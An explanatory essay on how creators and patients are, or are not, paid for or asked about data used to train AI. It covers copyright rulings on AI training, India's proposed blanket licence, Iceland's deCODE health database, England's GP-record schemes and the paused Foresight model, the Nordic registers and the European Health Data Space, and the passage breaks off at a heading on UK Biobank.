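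That case involved ROSS Intelligence, a start-up whose AI search engine answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. To train it, ROSS hired a firm that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers took many of their questions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, using its headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Judge Bibas (2025) first left fair use to a jury, but later changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters over 2,243 headnotes. According to the law firm Klehr Harrison, he found that two of the four fair use factors favoured ROSS, but gave most weight to the effect on the market, including a possible market in training data.

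The Third Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which ROSS had copied to compete directly. She noted that ROSS's system returned existing text and generated none. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test how widely her reasoning applies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

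The court opinions in that dispute are a kind of population dataset. Judges on public salaries wrote them, and nobody owns the copyright, so ROSS could use all ten million for free. It was liable only for copying the summaries that a private publisher had added.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for generative AI developers on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training language models on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning that it put the books to a very different use. He did not excuse Anthropic for building a library from more than seven million pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had not produced evidence of harm to their market. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with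 competing works. Neither judge's decision binds other courts, and the Third Circuit's binds only federal courts in its own region.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) in The Rio Times. It covers about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each before lawyers' fees, and authors often split the payment with their publishers. Only books with a timely copyright registration qualified, and people who wrote the web pages in the same training data received nothing. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The payment was for how Anthropic got the books, so under Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought a copy of each one could train on them and owe nothing more.

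### A compulsory licence in India

India's government has considered a way to pay far more creators without asking any of them for permission. Its industry department appointed an eight-member committee in April 2025, and the committee published a working paper that December. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025) describes a plan under which developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and no owner could refuse. Developers would pay royalties to a single non-profit body, which would pass the money to creators through copyright societies. Creators outside those societies could register their works and collect royalties too.

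The committee rejected a free exception for training because it would leave creators unable to seek payment. It thought an opt-out would fail small creators, who often lack the means to find out that a company has copied their work. It also thought individual negotiations would be unworkable at the scale of the internet. Developers would have to disclose the types and sources of their training data, and these disclosures would guide how the money is divided.

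According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), developers would pay a fixed percentage of their worldwide revenue, but only once they sold a product. Systems already earning money would also be covered. The committee did not set the rate. BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training* reports that a government-appointed panel would set it, subject to court review. Worldwide revenue is an ambitious base, because if twenty countries each took 1%, a company would pay out a fifth of its revenue.

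Such a licence removes the need to trace and bargain with millions of owners, but it also takes away their power to collectively withhold their work, so the price depends on the panel. It still pays only copyright owners. Patients would get nothing for their medical records, since any copyright in a doctor's notes belongs to the doctor or the employer.

The plan remains a proposal. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared its next paper, due in February. Rediff Money's *AI Copyright* (2025) says that paper will deal with copyright in what AI produces. A court ruling has also weakened the case for paying. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI. He took the provisional view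 that the training was fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* quotes his reasoning that needing licences "from multiple sources" would make language models uneconomic. This is a good objection to separate negotiations, but the committee's plan largely avoids the problem because it involves one licence and one payment.

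Both sides have challenged parts of the ruling. Bansal held that Indian copyright law applied because OpenAI had accessed the articles from India. OpenAI replied in a November filing that the law cannot apply to training on servers abroad, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026), and the court listed the appeal for 5 December. If OpenAI wins, Indian publishers may be unable to challenge foreign training in Indian courts. Parliament could still impose a royalty on AI companies' sales in India, wherever they trained their models.

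## What happened when Iceland licensed its health records to one company?

A government that controls health records can set its terms before a company gets access. Iceland did this in 1998, when parliament passed a law allowing one company to build a database from the medical records of the whole population, about 270,000 people. The company, deCODE genetics, would pay for the database and could profit from it for 12 years, but it never entered any records.

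### A law written with the company

Kári Stefánsson, an Icelandic neurologist who had been a professor at Harvard, founded deCODE in 1996 to find genes that contribute to common diseases. Iceland suited the work because it had health records going back to 1915 and family trees going back about a thousand years. Most Icelanders also descend from a small number of settlers, so there are fewer irrelevant genetic differences between sick and healthy people.

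In February 1998 the Swiss drug company Roche agreed to work with deCODE on up to 12 diseases for five years. News reports valued the deal at over $200 million, but that was the maximum. In deCODE genetics' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2000), filed before it sold shares to the public, the company said it "may receive" that sum in research funding and milestone payments. Its revenue from all sources in 1998 and 1999 totaled $29 million. Roche also bought a stake of less than 10%, according to In Vivo (1998), and Moran reported in BioWorld Today that Roche promised to give Icelanders any medicine that came out of the research for free.

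The Roche research used samples from volunteers. The national database was a separate plan, and it needed a new law. Árnason and Árnason (2004), in *Informed Democratic Consent?*, trace its first draft to a fax that deCODE sent the health ministry in September 1997. The prime minister wanted parliament to pass the bill within weeks of its introduction in spring 1998, but doctors, scientists and opposition members forced a delay until the autumn. The revised bill let patients opt out, which the first version had not. Opposition members proposed an alternative that allowed only temporary databases, one for each approved study, but the health minister blocked a joint debate on the two bills. Parliament passed the Health Sector Database Act on 17 December 1998 by 37 votes to 20.

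### What each side would get

The Act relied on presumed consent, which treated patients as having agreed unless they refused by sending a form to the Director General of Public Health, which they could do at any time. According to the text in the National Institutes of Health's *Iceland's Research Resources* (2004), nobody could enter data until six months after the Act took effect. Patients had no right to remove data once it was entered, so those six months seemed to be their only sure chance to keep all their data out.

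In January 2000 the government gave deCODE an exclusive licence, meaning that no other company could build or run the database. Merz, McGee and Sankar (2004), in *'Iceland Inc.'?*, describe what deCODE agreed to pay:

- the cost of computerising records in clinics and hospitals, and of building and running the database
- the government's related expenses
- 70 million krónur a year (about $800,000), rising with inflation
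- 6% of its annual pre-tax profit, up to another 70 million krónur

In return, deCODE could link the medical records to its own family trees and genetic data, and use them for its own research and for paying clients. The health ministry would get statistics for free. Other researchers could query the database through deCODE for a fee.

The fixed payment came to about $3 a year for each Icelander. To pay the full profit share, deCODE would have needed a pre-tax profit of nearly 1.2 billion krónur, or about $13 million. It lost $23 million in 1999 and, according to The Pharma Letter's *deCODE's FY 2006 net loss deepens 36.1%* (2007), $85.5 million in 2006. Drug research companies often lose money for years while people invest in the hope of later success, so a share of annual profit was a poor way for the state to gain from deCODE's growth. When the company sold shares to the public in July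 2000, it raised $173 million, or $610 for each Icelander. If the government had held shares, it could have sold some then, but it would have risked keeping them too long, because the price fell from about $25 to under $2.

The Act was better at protecting Iceland if deCODE failed. The company could not sell the licence or the database or use either as collateral, and its creditors could not seize them. A government committee would hold an up-to-date copy of the database, and the state would keep the right to use the software after the licence ended. But these terms did not cover what deCODE would learn from the records.

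### Objections and opt-outs

The Icelandic Medical Association opposed the plan, and in October 1998 doctors and scientists founded a campaign group, Mannvernd, to fight it. Their main concern was confidentiality. In the lecture *Centralized Health Databases* (2014), Snædal, the chair of the association's ethics committee, recalls that most doctors found it "unthinkable" that a private company would sell information from their patients' records. Some people told Merz and colleagues that patients would trust their doctors less and that a few doctors were pressuring patients to opt out.

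The government replied that the data would be coded so that nobody could identify a patient. It also argued that the database would help officials manage rising health costs, create skilled jobs and pay for computerised records, which earlier plans had failed to fund. Critics answered that coding would come too late to protect privacy, because about 300 transcribers would first have to read 15 years of old records in a country where most people are related to one another.

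The licence also raised fears of a monopoly over research. The ministry told the US National Institutes of Health that deCODE would not have exclusive use of the database, but every question still had to go through the company. deCODE received exclusivity in return for paying the costs. Merz and colleagues accept that governments can sometimes justify such a trade when a public resource would otherwise go unused, but they thought this database served the company more than the public, because health officials probably would not have paid to collect 15 years of old records and letting people opt out made the data less useful for public health. deCODE had paid part of the researchers' salaries, which makes their criticism somewhat more credible.

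Critics also doubted that anyone independent would supervise the project. In 1999 the health minister replaced the national ethics committee. The university and doctors' and nurses' associations had nominated most of the old committee's members, while ministers and the Director General of Public Health appointed the new committee. Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement*, notes that the old committee had begun to criticise the database.

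In *Decoding broken promises*, Sigurdsson, a member of Mannvernd, writes that Stefánsson called the group a "completely inconsequential organisation". Stefánsson could point to polls in which about three-quarters of Icelanders supported the plan, but in a Gallup poll taken around the time of the vote, only 13% said they understood it well.

By 17 June 1999, when the six months ended, about 9,000 people had opted out, or about 3% of the population, according to Lewis in *Iceland's Public Supports Database, But Scientists Object*. *Coding and Consent* (Árnason, 2004) reports that the total had reached 20,426, or about 7%, by 30 June 2003. The other 93% had not necessarily agreed. Merz and colleagues found no opt-out forms in two of the three clinics they visited. Gertz cites an interview with a flight attendant who did not want anyone to know whether she would die young of a heart attack, but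 did not bother to opt out because the whole thing "seemed a bit unreal".

Two lawyers offered to negotiate payments for people who had opted out and were willing to rejoin for a price. This kind of collective bargaining could have given Icelanders a larger share, but Árnason reports that they showed no interest. He guesses that most people who opted out thought it was wrong that nobody had asked them.

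The doctors won one concession in August 2001, when deCODE agreed to delete data already in the database if a patient asked, and the medical association dropped its opposition. The agreement had no legal force, and many of the association's members remained opposed.

### Could parliament consent for everyone?

deCODE's leaders had a more ambitious defence of presumed consent:

1. Research on a whole population needs the consent of the community.
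2. Icelanders debated the plan for months, most supported it in polls, and their elected parliament approved it.
3. The nation therefore consented, and anyone who disagreed could still opt out.

The anthropologists Gísli Pálsson and Paul Rabinow agreed with the second step and called the decision the product of "informed democratic consent". Árnason and Árnason disagree, arguing that a community's approval of a project does not give it the right to enrol each of its members. They also think the debate was too poor to count as informed consent, because the government rushed the bill, ignored expert criticism and worked closely with the company that would benefit.

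Their first point cannot apply to every use of medical records. Parliaments often let health officials collect data without asking patients, and Iceland already had 13 registers covering cancer, abortions, infectious diseases and more. Merz and colleagues defend such registers because a state that provides health care needs to monitor it. Parliament's approval is a weaker mandate when the data is used mainly for a company's profit, because patients then have less reason to see taking part as their contribution to a shared public service.

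The second point is harder to turn into a general rule, since many laws pass after hurried and confused debates. But companies rarely write the first draft of a law that gives them an exclusive licence. The right to opt out also did little to protect people with dementia or severe mental illness, who were unlikely to follow the debate or fill in a form.

Árnason suggests asking each person to sign a general authorisation after learning what the database is for, who will supervise it and how to withdraw. This would be less demanding than fully informed consent to every study, which he thinks is impossible for a database with no fixed research plan. If public support was as strong as the company believed, most people would have signed.

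### The daughter's case

Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir was a teenager in February 2000, when her mother asked the authorities to keep the records of Ragnhildur's father, who had died in 1991, out of the database. The Medical Director of Health refused a year later because the Act let people opt out only for themselves. Ragnhildur sued the state, lost in the district court and won on appeal on 27 November 2003.

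In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), Iceland's Supreme Court held that Ragnhildur could not exercise her late father's rights, which generally end at death under Icelandic law. But she could bring the case to protect her own privacy, because his records could reveal inherited traits that she might share. Gertz points out that the same reasoning might let Icelanders object to the inclusion of a living parent's records, or perhaps a grandparent's.

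The judges then asked whether the Act protected privacy as the constitution required. They accepted that the coding was secure, but the licence seemed to require only that patients' identity numbers be coded and their names and exact addresses removed. Age, home town, marital status, education, job and illness could still identify someone. In a village of 800 people, for example, perhaps ten are 47, and only one of them may be a divorced teacher.

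deCODE planned to answer questions only about groups of at least ten people, but the Act contained no such limit. It also did not specify which details hospitals could transfer or what kinds of questions users could ask. The government relied on supervisory committees and licence conditions to fill these gaps. The court ruled that they could not replace clear rules in the law, because officials could change the conditions and the committees had no firm legal standards to apply.

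The judges held that letting a private company have patients' records without their explicit consent did not necessarily violate the constitution. Iceland's data protection authority, Persónuvernd, draws the same conclusion in *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, as long as parliament does its utmost to prevent identification. The ruling upheld Guðmundsdóttir's right to keep her father's records out of the database, but it did not strike down the Act.

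### Why nobody built it

The project had already stalled when the Supreme Court ruled, though Snædal calls the ruling "a huge blow" for the company. In October 2002, 13 months before the ruling, Stefánsson wrote to the national hospital in Reykjavik to postpone talks on its records indefinitely. The hospital served more than half the population, so a national database was hardly possible without it. The court noted that work on the database had not started and might never start.

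Lack of money was probably the main reason deCODE never built the database. IT World Canada's *Iceland's database tussle* estimated that the database would cost between $135 million and $250 million. deCODE lost more than $100 million in the first nine months of 2002 and laid off about a third of its staff that September. By early 2003 its market value was a little over $110 million.

Technical problems lengthened the delay, and they concerned the same weakness that the court later found in the Act. Three years after the licence was granted, the data protection commission had examined only about half of the material it needed, and identification remained its most urgent concern. deCODE was slow to send specifications and kept changing the design. Doctors' resistance had a less direct effect, because most health institutions signed contracts, some under pressure from the authorities. But the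 doctors' campaign had already delayed the Act and kept consent in dispute while the stock market boom that might have paid for the database ended.

Because of the ruling, deCODE could not have resumed the work when its finances recovered unless parliament also amended the law. Snædal mentions a plan in 2007 or 2008 to revive the idea in a different form, but the economic crisis stopped it.

### The research that went ahead

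deCODE had less need of the national database because it had recruited volunteers. By the end of 2002 about 80,000 people had given blood samples and health information with express consent, and they included more than 90% of Icelanders over 65. Volunteers could choose between two forms. One allowed a single study, after which researchers had to destroy the sample, and the other also allowed later research that the ethics and data protection authorities approved. Using these samples, deCODE identified genes involved in stroke, osteoporosis and schizophrenia.

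Volunteering drew much less opposition than the database, though Sigurdsson argues that elderly patients may have found it hard to refuse doctors who worked with deCODE. Árnason doubts that even the broader form covered linking genetic data to full medical records. Volunteers also could not consent for their relatives. By 2014 the company held samples from about 100,000 people, and Snædal explains how it could combine their genetic data with family trees to estimate the genes of Icelanders who had never taken part. Parliament was then debating whether to allow this.

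deCODE outlasted the database plan, but it changed owners. It filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States in November 2009, and a group led by two of its early investors bought the business. The 12-year licence would have run out in January 2012. In December 2012 the American drug company Amgen agreed to buy deCODE for $415 million. *After deCODE, NextCODE* (Drug Discovery News, 2013) reports that deCODE then gave a new company, NextCODE Health, an exclusive licence for diagnostic uses. deCODE still had the volunteers' samples in its collection two years after the Amgen deal.

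### What Icelanders received

The state got neither the national database nor the computerised records that were supposed to come with it. Its profit share was worth nothing in years when deCODE made a loss, and the licence gave it no shares, so it had no claim on the $415 million Amgen paid for deCODE. Roche's promise of free medicines depended on a drug reaching the market. In 2004, deCODE said its drugs were still in clinical trials (Mail & Guardian, *Icelandic DNA project*, 2004).

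Icelanders got about 300 jobs at deCODE by 2000, many of which the company cut two years later. They also got a free website where they can look up how they are related to other Icelanders, and disease research that benefits people everywhere. Some had bought deCODE shares, reportedly for as much as $65 each before the company went public, and lost much of their money.

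## When do people accept databases they must opt out of?

The number of people who refuse to be in a health database is a poor guide to whether the scheme survives. Iceland never built its database, even though about 93% of its people had not opted out. England has since tried twice to pool its family doctors' records and given up both times, and in 2025 it paused an AI model trained on the records of 57 million people. Denmark, Sweden and Finland give patients less room to refuse, yet they run national health databases, the oldest of which dates from the 1940s.

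### Two attempts to collect England's GP records

Britain's family doctors, called general practitioners (GPs), hold the fullest record of most people's health. English hospitals have sent details of admissions to a central database since 1989, but GP records mostly stayed in the practice. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave a national body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, the power to require practices to hand over their records.

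NHS England used that power for a plan called care.data, announced in 2013. Every month the centre would copy diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals from each practice, along with each patient's NHS number, date of birth and postcode, and link them to hospital records. Researchers, health service planners and companies could then apply for the linked data.

In January 2014 NHS England sent 26.5 million households a leaflet that did not mention care.data by name and had no opt-out form, so anyone who objected had to contact their practice. In a BBC poll that February, 29% of adults remembered receiving it. Doctors' organisations complained, and NHS England postponed the collection. Days later, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the health service had already supplied 13 years of hospital records, covering 47 million patients, to a society of actuaries, who used them to help insurers price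 cover for serious illness. Parliament responded in the Care Act 2014, which allowed the centre to release data only for health and care purposes.

The opt-out also failed. In 2015 the centre admitted it had not acted on about 700,000 objections, because applying them as worded would have interfered with patients' own care, such as invitations to cancer screening. About 1.2 million people, or 2% of the population, had objected by the time the government closed care.data in July 2016.

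The national data opt-out replaced those objections in May 2018. Patients can set it online to keep their confidential records out of research and planning, but it covers only information that identifies them. HSJ, a trade magazine for health managers, reported an earlier dispute over the same limit. Campaigners argued that the NHS was ignoring objections when it released hospital data without names, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator, found that the NHS had followed its code on anonymisation. Patients who want to keep their GP records from leaving the practice at all need to send the practice a separate form.

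In May 2021 the centre, by then called NHS Digital, announced a second collection of GP records, to begin on 1 July. Practices would replace names and NHS numbers with codes before sending the records, though NHS Digital could reverse the coding in some circumstances. Patients had about six weeks to hand in the opt-out form, and this time NHS Digital did not send a leaflet to every home. Nearly 1.3 million people registered a national data opt-out in June. Ministers delayed the start to September, then dropped the date, and the planned collection never began. When they dropped the date, they promised that collection would not start until NHS Digital could delete the records of people who opted out late, and that researchers would work only inside a secure environment.

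According to *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (Stanciuc, 2026), James Frith, the minister for health innovation, later told members of parliament that the 2021 plan pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%. His starting figure looks too low, because objections from the care.data years had already carried over into the national opt-out, but the rate still at least doubled. Many of these people also used the wrong tool to keep their GP records in the practice. The national opt-out would not have done that, but it did remove their identifiable hospital records from research unrelated to the plan.

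### What Foresight was built to do

During Covid, researchers got the GP data that the two plans had failed to collect. Under emergency directions in 2020, practices sent records to a national dataset for pandemic research. It covers 98% of English practices and holds diagnoses, prescriptions, treatments and vaccinations, according to *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records*. It excludes anyone who died before November 2019, because the collectors considered them irrelevant to Covid.

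In May 2025 researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training Foresight on this dataset, linked to hospital and other records. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, from November 2018 to December 2023. The team's own figures vary. Ellershaw's slides, *Foresight* (2025), give 57 million people and about 8 billion events, while *Foresight-SDE*, by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The team may have counted at different stages of cleaning the data.

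Foresight works much like Delphi-2M. The main difference is that its sequences include operations, medications and the calendar year as well as diagnoses. To estimate a risk, the researchers run the model many times from the same history. If 40 of 1,000 simulated futures include a heart attack, the estimated risk is 4%. They planned to test the model on about 1,500 diseases, over the 30 days after a Covid infection and over all of 2023, and to compare it with a much simpler statistical model. They also planned to check whether its predictions were equally good across ages, sexes and ethnic groups.

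UCLH Biomedical Research Centre described much wider ambitions to find high-risk groups early enough to treat them, reveal unequal care and help the NHS plan. Ellershaw's slides also list simulated clinical trials. Real World Data Science (2025) argued that the NHS should train its own national model, partly because such models perform predictably better with more computing power.

Foresight needed surprisingly little computing power. The model has 243 million weights, and training took four days on eight Nvidia chips. Those 768 chip-hours would cost perhaps a thousand dollars at commercial rates. Staff, failed attempts and the secure system cost far more, but the data was clearly the scarce resource.

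NHS England kept the data and the model's weights in its secure data environment, and NHS staff must check any result before it leaves. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, the engineer Peter Bannister pointed out that someone still had to decide how companies could work with the model.

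Patients had less control. People who had told their practice not to share their GP records were left out of the GP data, but ZME Science reports that this opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. No one could remove a person's record from the model after training. *Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier, much smaller version. At one of the hospital trusts that supplied data for it, patients could opt out even of anonymised use, so the opt-out for the national version was weaker.

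The weak opt-out matters because, as in Iceland, records without names can still be used to identify people. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that de-identifying records this detailed is "notoriously challenging" and that such models should stay under strict NHS control. DESIblitz reports that an NHS data official conceded that nobody can rule out re-identification completely.

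### The GPs' objection

On 29 May 2025, three weeks after the announcement, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England. The committee said nobody had told it that GP data collected for Covid research was being used to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to report itself to the ICO and stop processing the data in the meantime. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

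In a statement quoted by Digital Health, NHS England replied that the work fell under a data sharing agreement with a research consortium, and that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement. The researchers also said that Foresight was Covid research because it would predict the pandemic's direct and indirect effects.

The dispute is about what counts as an "indirect" effect of Covid. Covid disrupted almost every kind of care, so researchers could learn something real about the pandemic from a model of missed diagnoses and late heart treatment. But if any disease counts as an indirect effect, a limit to Covid research rules out almost nothing. The public announcement made a narrow reading of that limit harder to believe. UCLH's version mentions the restriction once, near the end, after several paragraphs on heart attacks, prevention and NHS planning.

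medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, complained to the ICO that July. It argued that the project had relied on a broad approval from 2020, although the work began only in 2023, and that the public register of data uses had one line that did not describe it. Outsiders cannot fully check how the regulator dealt with this. When someone asked for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that it withheld part of the information.

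medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to the project, gives the fullest account of the result. It reports that the ICO held NHS England legally responsible, rather than Health Data Research UK, which arranged the researchers' access. The ICO also accepted that Foresight was a Covid project because NHS England had accepted it. After the pause, eight other projects from the same consortium went before the NHS's independent Advisory Group for Data, and most had to improve their applications, but Foresight never went before the group.

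In 2026 the government issued a new direction that lets researchers use the Covid GP data for other purposes. That removed the rule at the centre of the GPs' objection, but Foresight remains paused.

### What the preprint shows

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the project. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the preprint "confirms it has no evidence of success". In the passage it quotes, the researchers say that before the pause they had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset. They had also predicted Covid outcomes for patients held back for testing and calculated how accurate the predictions were, but they had not yet asked NHS England to check and release those results.

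The critics are right that nobody has published a measure of how well Foresight predicts anything, so nobody outside the project can tell whether it beats the simple statistical model it was meant to be compared with. NHS England nevertheless states in its case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", a claim readers cannot test. medConfidential reasonably asks what the ministers and officials who praised the project in May 2025 could have based their praise on.

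However, the lack of published results is not a sign that the model failed. Ellershaw's slides list three aims: to show that the NHS can train AI on national records, to show that such a model predicts the effects of Covid, and to start a debate about how the NHS should use its data. The team says it met the first. The second is unresolved, and the evidence that could settle it is in an environment the researchers can no longer use. Delphi-2M's published results make it plausible that a model of this kind would work, but they come from a different dataset.

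Keeping the Foresight model inside the health service protected the public's control, but no doctor has used it to treat anyone, so patients have not yet benefited.

### Palantir and the new opt-outs

The Federated Data Platform is software that helps hospitals coordinate care and manage appointments. The American company Palantir supplies it under a contract worth about £330 million. The platform has become the main reason English patients hear about health data, although it was not built to train AI on the population's records. Critics object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and its ties to the Trump administration. The Lowdown's *Calls to cut links with Palantir, as benefits shrink and costs rise* (2026) describes pressure on ministers not to renew the contract.

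People also disagree about whether the platform works. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) answers findings of "no improvement" with NHS figures showing that a Palantir tool cut hospital delays by as much as 28%. *UK fears grow over AI giant Palantir's health service deal* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes growing public concern. In November 2026 ministers continued the contract to 2029 and announced a process that could end it then, according to *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026), written for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the deal.

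In a letter to parliament's health committee dated 21 August 2026, Frith reported about 20,000 extra opt-outs when the government announced the platform in 2023 and about 60,000 more in the four months before he wrote. He worried that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to share data with the NHS, and warned that the NHS's ten-year plan depends on people sharing it.

Sixty thousand people are about 0.1% of England's population, and less than a twentieth of the number who opted out in June 2021 alone. The link to Palantir is an inference from timing. Frith blamed increased media interest, and his figures do not show why any individual opted out. As in 2021, opting out also does not stop the use of data that people seem to be objecting to. A national data opt-out keeps identifiable records from researchers and planners, but hospitals can still use the platform to treat the patient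 who opted out. A dispute about hospital software therefore reduces the data available for medical research.

### Nordic registers

Denmark has recorded every known cancer since 1943 and hospital admissions since 1977. Since 1968 each resident has had a personal number, which appears in tax, education and health records and lets researchers link them. The law requires hospitals to report without patients' consent, and patients generally cannot opt out. Researchers with approval analyse coded records on government servers and take away only summary results.

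Sweden's compulsory registers, which cover cancer, births, prescriptions and hospital care, work in a similar way. Patients can refuse to be included in its separate quality registers, which hospitals use to compare treatment results, and can have their data deleted.

The Danish registers have lasted through many governments and at least one serious security failure. In 2015 the institute that ran them mailed two unencrypted discs with health data on about 5.3 million people, and the postal service delivered them to a Chinese visa office by mistake. The registers continued after officials disclosed the error the next year.

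The legitimacy of the registers is harder to judge. The law clearly authorizes them, but people have no real way to refuse, so the absence of a mass opt-out shows very little. Lawsuits and protests have been rare, which suggests that people accept the registers, or perhaps that few think about them.

A Danish database of GP records began with legal permission to collect data on a few chronic diseases, but grew to include nearly every diagnosis that GPs recorded. In 2014, after doctors and journalists raised the alarm, the authorities concluded that much of the collection was illegal. The operators stopped collecting data and destroyed the database the following year.

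Finland has a newer system in which a single authority issues permits to use health and social care data. A 2019 law created this authority, Findata, which began work in 2020. Before that, a researcher who wanted hospital, prescription and benefits records had to apply to each body that held them. Findata can now issue one permit for all of them. It collects and links the records, replaces identities with codes, and gives the researcher access in a secure environment.

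The law lists the permitted purposes, including scientific research, statistics, teaching and planning by public authorities. Companies may apply, but those developing products get only summary statistics unless their work counts as scientific research. A patient can object on personal grounds, which is a weaker right than a general opt-out. Findata continued to operate after the government changed in 2023, although researchers have complained about its delays and fees.

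### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is extending a version of this model to about 450 million people through the European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation. Its rules on research and other secondary uses begin to apply in March 2029, and to genetic data in 2031. Each country must set up bodies like Findata. Hospitals, clinics and many companies that hold health data will have to make it available when such a body grants a permit.

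The regulation explicitly permits using the data to train AI. It bans using the data to make decisions that harm individuals, set insurance or credit terms, choose job applicants, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. A permit holder who ignores these bans can lose access and face fines.

The European Commission's original 2022 proposal had no opt-out. The final text lets anyone opt out at any time, without giving a reason, and reverse the choice later. But there are three gaps:

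- The opt-out applies only where a dataset can identify the person.
- It does not affect permits that the authorities granted earlier, so a company that is already training on the data can continue.
- Governments may override it for some important public purposes, such as protection against serious health threats.

Users can download only anonymous results from the environment. A company that trains a model under a permit can therefore take the weights away only if they count as anonymous. Europe's privacy regulators judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. The limit on downloads therefore determines who controls the model, even though the regulation contains nothing about who owns the weights.

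Fees must be proportionate to the cost of providing the data, including preparing it, and do not give the public a share of profits. A developer could earn a billion euros from a model trained on these records and owe the hospitals only their costs. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing. Under the regulation, the public's return is meant to be open knowledge and better products.

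### Which differences explain the outcomes

| Scheme | Notice | Limits on use | Role of companies | Way to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data, closed in 2016 | A leaflet that few remembered | Broad until 2014 | Could apply for data | Through the GP, often not applied |
| 2021 GP plan, never began | About six weeks | Research and planning | Could apply for data | A form at the practice |
| Foresight, paused in 2025 | A press release, after work had begun | Covid research | Supplied computing, no access | Covered GP records only |
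| Danish hospital register, running | Little to individuals | Set by law | Indirect, through approved research | Generally none |
| Danish GP database, destroyed in 2015 | Little to individuals | Exceeded its permission | Minor | Little |
| Finnish permits, running | Little to individuals | Listed in law | Mostly summary statistics | Objection on personal grounds |

In these cases, databases with a stronger right to refuse were not more likely to survive. The English schemes that broke down offered an opt-out, while Denmark's surviving hospital register generally does not. When the NHS failed to apply 700,000 opt-outs, it gave people evidence that its promises were unreliable. Offering an opt-out and then not honouring it may do more damage than not offering one.

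Lack of notice plausibly contributed to opposition in England, where people learned of each scheme late or from newspapers. It cannot be the whole explanation, because few Danes get a letter about their registers either. Danes have had decades to get used to the registers, whereas English patients had only weeks to get used to each scheme.

The strongest evidence is for limits on purpose, because some schemes differ in little else. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of myocardial infarction* used the same GP dataset as Foresight, through the same consortium and in the same secure environment, to study heart attacks and strokes during the pandemic. Studies like this ran for years without a comparable dispute. Foresight's purpose looked wider, and GPs objected within weeks. But Foresight was also a generative AI model with a national publicity campaign, and either might have alarmed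 doctors by itself. The Danish GP database failed when its operators exceeded their permission, while the hospital registers next to it survived.

Company involvement seems to increase suspicion, but a scheme can fail for other reasons. The GPs who complained about Foresight objected to its use of Covid data, not to Amazon's involvement. Danish drug companies benefit from register research, and this has not provoked mass refusal.

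Acceptance may depend as much on the kind of record as on any rule. Each English breakdown involved GP records, as did Denmark's, and GPs could resist because they hold the records and answer to patients for them. Hospital databases in both countries attracted less opposition. OpenSAFELY, a platform built for Covid research that has operated since 2020, suggests that GP data can still be used. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on antipsychotic prescribing* explains that the platform covers 99% of English practices and analyses coded records inside the data centres of the companies that already store them, so no one has to move a national copy. Researchers send in their code and get summary results back, and the platform publishes a log of what they run.

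This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the countries differ in more than their rules. Nordic citizens tend to trust public institutions more than the British do, which could explain both why the laws are lenient and why few people objected. The European Health Data Space will offer a better test from 2029, when countries with very different levels of trust start using the same permits, bans and opt-out. If opt-out rates still vary widely, people's trust in the government running the scheme probably matters more than its design.

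## Why have volunteer biobanks lasted?

UK Biobank asked people for consent first, whereas England's GP schemes set out to collect every patient's records unless the patient objected. UK Biobank invited about nine million people aged 40 to 69, and the half a million who came to an assessment centre between 2006 and 2010 signed a consent form before giving blood. Its terms have stayed in place through two changes of governing party, and researchers on more than 4,000 projects have downloaded its data. In 2026 sellers in China offered volunteers' records online, and the charity closed its research platform for months, but very few volunteers withdrew.

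### What the volunteers agreed to

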